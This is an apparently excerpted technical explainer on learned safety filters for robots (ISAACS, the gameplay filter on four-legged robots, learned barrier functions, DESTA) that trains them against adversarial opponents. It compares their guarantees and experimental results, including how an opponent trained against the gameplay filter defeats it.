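ISAACS trains a safety controller and an opponent together in a simulator, along with a critic that estimates the safety value. The opponent updates more often than the controller, so it can adapt to the controller's current policy. ISAACS also ranks past controllers and opponents, and draws training opponents from this ranking, favouring those that win most often. This discourages the controller from specialising against a single opponent.

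Hsu and colleagues chose a simulated race car with five state variables, a problem just small enough for a grid to solve nearly exactly. The grid held about 91 million values, while the learned networks had about 70,000 parameters. The critic had a false-safe rate of 1.4 per cent and a false-unsafe rate of 20.4 per cent. Against the worst-case opponent from the grid, the learned controller failed from 10.4 per cent of the states that were really safe. The learned opponent was weaker than the grid's. In 12 per cent of the states where the controller could fail, a simulated run against the learned opponent ended safely.

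Because of such errors, the filter in ISAACS does not rely on the learned opponent at all. Before each action of the task policy, it does the following:

1. Simulate the proposed action and then $H$ steps of the learned safety controller, without disturbances.
2. Compute steering and speed corrections that would bring the car back to this planned path.
3. Around each point of the path, compute a region that contains every position the car could reach under any permitted disturbance.
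4. Allow the action if none of these regions touches an unsafe state and the corrections stay within what the car can do. Otherwise, carry on with the last plan that passed.

Hsu and colleagues prove that if the first check succeeds, the car stays safe for at least $H+1$ steps under every permitted disturbance. The guarantee has no time limit if each plan must also end in a state where the car can stay safe forever, such as a standstill. A badly trained controller makes the filter block more actions but does not invalidate the proof. The proof depends on the equations of motion, the limits on the disturbances and a bound on the error from simplifying the equations in step 3. In the experiments, Hsu and colleagues allowed for this error by widening the disturbance limits by 5 per cent, which is a reasonable precaution but not a proved bound.

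They compared four filters from 395 starting states against the worst-case opponent from the grid:

| How the filter judges an action | Safe runs | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's value is at least 0 | 94% | none |
| Critic's value is at least 0.05 | 100% | none |
| Simulated run against the learned opponent | 99% | none |
| All permitted disturbances, 50 steps ahead | 100% | 51 steps, about 5 seconds |

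The second filter matched the last one only because someone had tuned its threshold, which is hard to do before running a real robot. The fourth filter keeps its guarantee by being cautious, and Nguyen and colleagues report that it overrode the task policy five times as often as an ideal filter would have.

### One simulated game on a walking robot

Such regions become too conservative and too slow to compute for a robot with dozens of state variables. The gameplay filter of Nguyen and colleagues instead uses the check in the third row of the table, which takes less computation. It simulates the proposed action, followed by the learned safety policy, while a learned opponent attacks throughout. If the simulated robot reaches a stable stance without falling, the real robot takes the action. Otherwise, the safety policy takes over.

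A single simulated run is enough in principle, because a policy that stays safe against the worst opponent stays safe against every other one. This holds only if the learned opponent is the worst one from the state in question.

The stable-stance condition matters when the simulation is short. In one test, a filter with this condition kept every run safe even when it simulated only ten steps ahead. A filter that only required the simulated robot not to fall within the horizon became less safe as the horizon shrank, because it did not account for falls just after it.

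Nguyen and colleagues built the filter for two four-legged robots, each with 36 state variables and 12 controls. In training, the opponent could push the robot's body with a force of up to 50 newtons, roughly the weight of 5 kilograms. A robot failed if anything except its feet touched the ground. People then tugged at the real robots as the robots walked to a goal. The robots also crossed uneven ground, which was absent from training. The table gives the results for one of the robots, the Spirit S40.

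| | No filter | Critic as filter | Gameplay filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with tugs, no fall | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Tugs withstood | 6 of 16 | 22 of 28 | 53 of 56 |
| Smallest peak force in a run with a fall | 41.4 N | 40.0 N | 52.7 N |
| Runs on uneven ground, no fall | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Average time to goal on uneven ground | 16.4 s | 33.5 s | 41.2 s |

With the gameplay filter, the robot fell only under forces above the 50 newtons it had trained for. It took two and a half times as long to cross the uneven ground as it did without a filter. Nguyen and colleagues caution that nobody can repeat a tug on the robot exactly, so small differences mean little.

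The second robot, the Go2, stayed upright in 8 of 10 runs with the filter and in 7 of 10 with the manufacturer's walking software. Both passed all five of their runs with forces within the limit, so these tests are little evidence that the filter is better than the manufacturer's software. There is stronger evidence that training against a learned opponent works better than training with random disturbances. In a separate pulling test on the S40, the safety policy trained against an opponent withstood 100 to 150 newtons, depending on the direction, while one trained with random disturbances withstood 43 to 72.

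### An opponent trained to beat the filter

Nguyen and colleagues also ran the harder test in simulation. They froze each trained controller, trained a new opponent to exploit it, and played 1,000 games from the same starting states for each pairing of controller and opponent. The opponent trained against the gameplay filter was the most dangerous for every controller that could survive at all.

| Controller | Safe against random disturbances | Safe against the most dangerous opponent |
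|---|---|---|
| Task policy without filter | 3% | 0% |
| Learned safety policy alone | 88% | 17% |
| Critic as filter | 86% | 10% |
| Gameplay filter | 84% | 3% |

The gameplay filter failed in 97 per cent of games against an opponent trained to defeat it, although random testing would have made it look fairly reliable. Some of the starting states may have been impossible to survive, so not every failure was the filter's mistake. But the safety policy alone survived 17 per cent of games against the same opponent from the same starting states. This suggests that in about one game in seven, the filter allowed an action it should have overridden, because the opponent in its simulation was too weak to reveal the danger.

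Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that training produces the worst-case opponent, and they advise against relying on the filter alone in a system whose failure would be unacceptable.

Later work has made the training more stable without closing this gap. *MAGICS* (2024) proves that a related training method converges to an equilibrium between the controller, the opponent and the critic if training starts close enough to it. Even at that equilibrium, the result shows only that the opponent can't improve its attack by changing it slightly, so a very different attack may still do more harm.

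*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) uses a neural network even for the simulator. This network, called a world model, learns from data to predict the robot's next internal state. The opponent perturbs these predictions, and the program ends a simulated run if it strays too far from the training data. Learning the simulator removes the need for hand-written equations of motion, but safety then also depends on the world model and on the test that decides when to end a run.

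### Barrier functions and robots that compete

A filter that waits until the safety value is about to turn negative has to intervene late and abruptly. A control barrier function limits how fast the robot may use up its margin. If $V$ serves as the barrier function, the filter allows an action $u$ only if

$$\min_d V\big(f(x,u,d)\big) \ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,V(x),$$

where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a robot whose safety value is 4 may take only actions that leave it at least 2 in the worst case, then at least 1, and so on. The value can therefore never become negative. Some action always passes this test if $V$ is exact, because the recursion implies that the best action keeps the value from falling at all.

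Engineers often have to design barrier functions by hand for each machine. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) instead learns them by training against an adversary. A learned function does not guarantee safety, because an error in the network can make a dangerous state appear safe or leave the robot with no permitted action.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, use a learned barrier function in a game between two four-legged robots. Each robot tries to be the first to reach the other's end of a 5.2 by 3 metre field. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers first train a safety filter against an opponent that tries to make the robot fail. They then train the robots to win with the filter on, and keep the same filter in real matches.

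Their theorem concerns perfect filters, which block every unsafe action and leave safe actions unchanged. If both players have such filters, any Nash equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium of the original game when both players must act safely. This is because if a player could gain by switching to another safe policy, the filter would leave that policy unchanged, so the player could also gain in the filtered game, contradicting the equilibrium.

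The theorem does not establish how well the policy does against a reckless opponent, because it compares only safe policies. It also applies only from states in which each robot can stay safe whatever the other does. Such states may be rare on a small field, where an equally fast opponent that does not avoid collisions might corner the robot. And the learned filters in the experiments only approximate perfect ones.

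In simulation, the method had higher win rates than eight other safe-learning methods, with 3,900 matches for each pairing in the version where both robots have the same task. It was also the least exploitable, measured by the net win rate of the strongest opponent that Wu and colleagues tried. An opponent trained against it might do better, as the gameplay filter's results show. In a test against a person, the robot used a feint to get past.

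With more than two robots, one could learn a barrier function for each pair and enforce them all at once. But an action that satisfies the barrier condition for one neighbour may violate it for another, for example when a robot stands between two others and has to back away from both. The argument that some action always satisfies the condition applies only to a single function that covers the whole group, and this function becomes harder to learn with every robot added.

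### A safety agent that pays to take over

The filters above override an action when they predict a failure. *DESTA* (Mguni, Islam and colleagues, 2023) instead adds a second agent that helps the robot by learning when to override. A task agent maximises reward, while a safety agent can take control at any step and choose the action. The safety agent incurs a fixed penalty $c$ each time it takes control, so it intervenes only where this prevents enough harm.

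Let $h_{\text{task}}$ be the expected future cost if the task agent's action goes ahead, and $h_{\text{safe}}$ the expected future cost after a takeover. The safety agent takes over if

$$h_{\text{safe}} + c \ \le\ h_{\text{task}}.$$

With $c = 5$ and $h_{\text{safe}} = 2$, DESTA's safety agent takes over when the task agent's action has an expected cost of 8 but not when the expected cost is 6. It therefore allows some avoidable harm by design. This makes DESTA an average-cost method, like MACPO, that does not protect against a worst-case opponent. In one experiment, a violation cost 100 and a takeover cost 5. If both numbers are on the same scale, taking over to prevent a violation with a probability below 5 per cent costs more than the expected violation.

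Mguni and colleagues prove that the safety agent's values converge to the optimal values for a given task policy. They extend the result to linear combinations of fixed features, where the error is at most $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$ times the smallest error those features allow, or about seven times at $\gamma = 0.99$. The algorithm they ran differs from the one in the proofs. Learning the values and the takeover rule together proved unstable, so they trained a separate neural network to decide when to take over. In the listed algorithm, this network takes only the state as input, although the method is meant to let the safety agent see the task agent's intended action before deciding.

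Mguni and colleagues tested DESTA on three small simulated tasks. On a network of one-way routes, it found the shortest safe route faster than six other methods, several of which kept crossing the unsafe zone for its higher reward. It also had the lowest safety costs in a task where a spacecraft had to land without drifting too far sideways, and in a grid world with dangerous cells. They also added the safety agent to a policy already trained on reward alone. After further training, the combination solved the route task safely.

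This last use is probably the most practical, because it needs neither a model of the game nor access to the original policy's internals. The safety agent still has to learn from violations, so the robot has to fail in a simulator first. None of the three tasks had an opponent, so the results do not show how well the takeover rule would work against one that looks for situations in which the safety agent stays passive.
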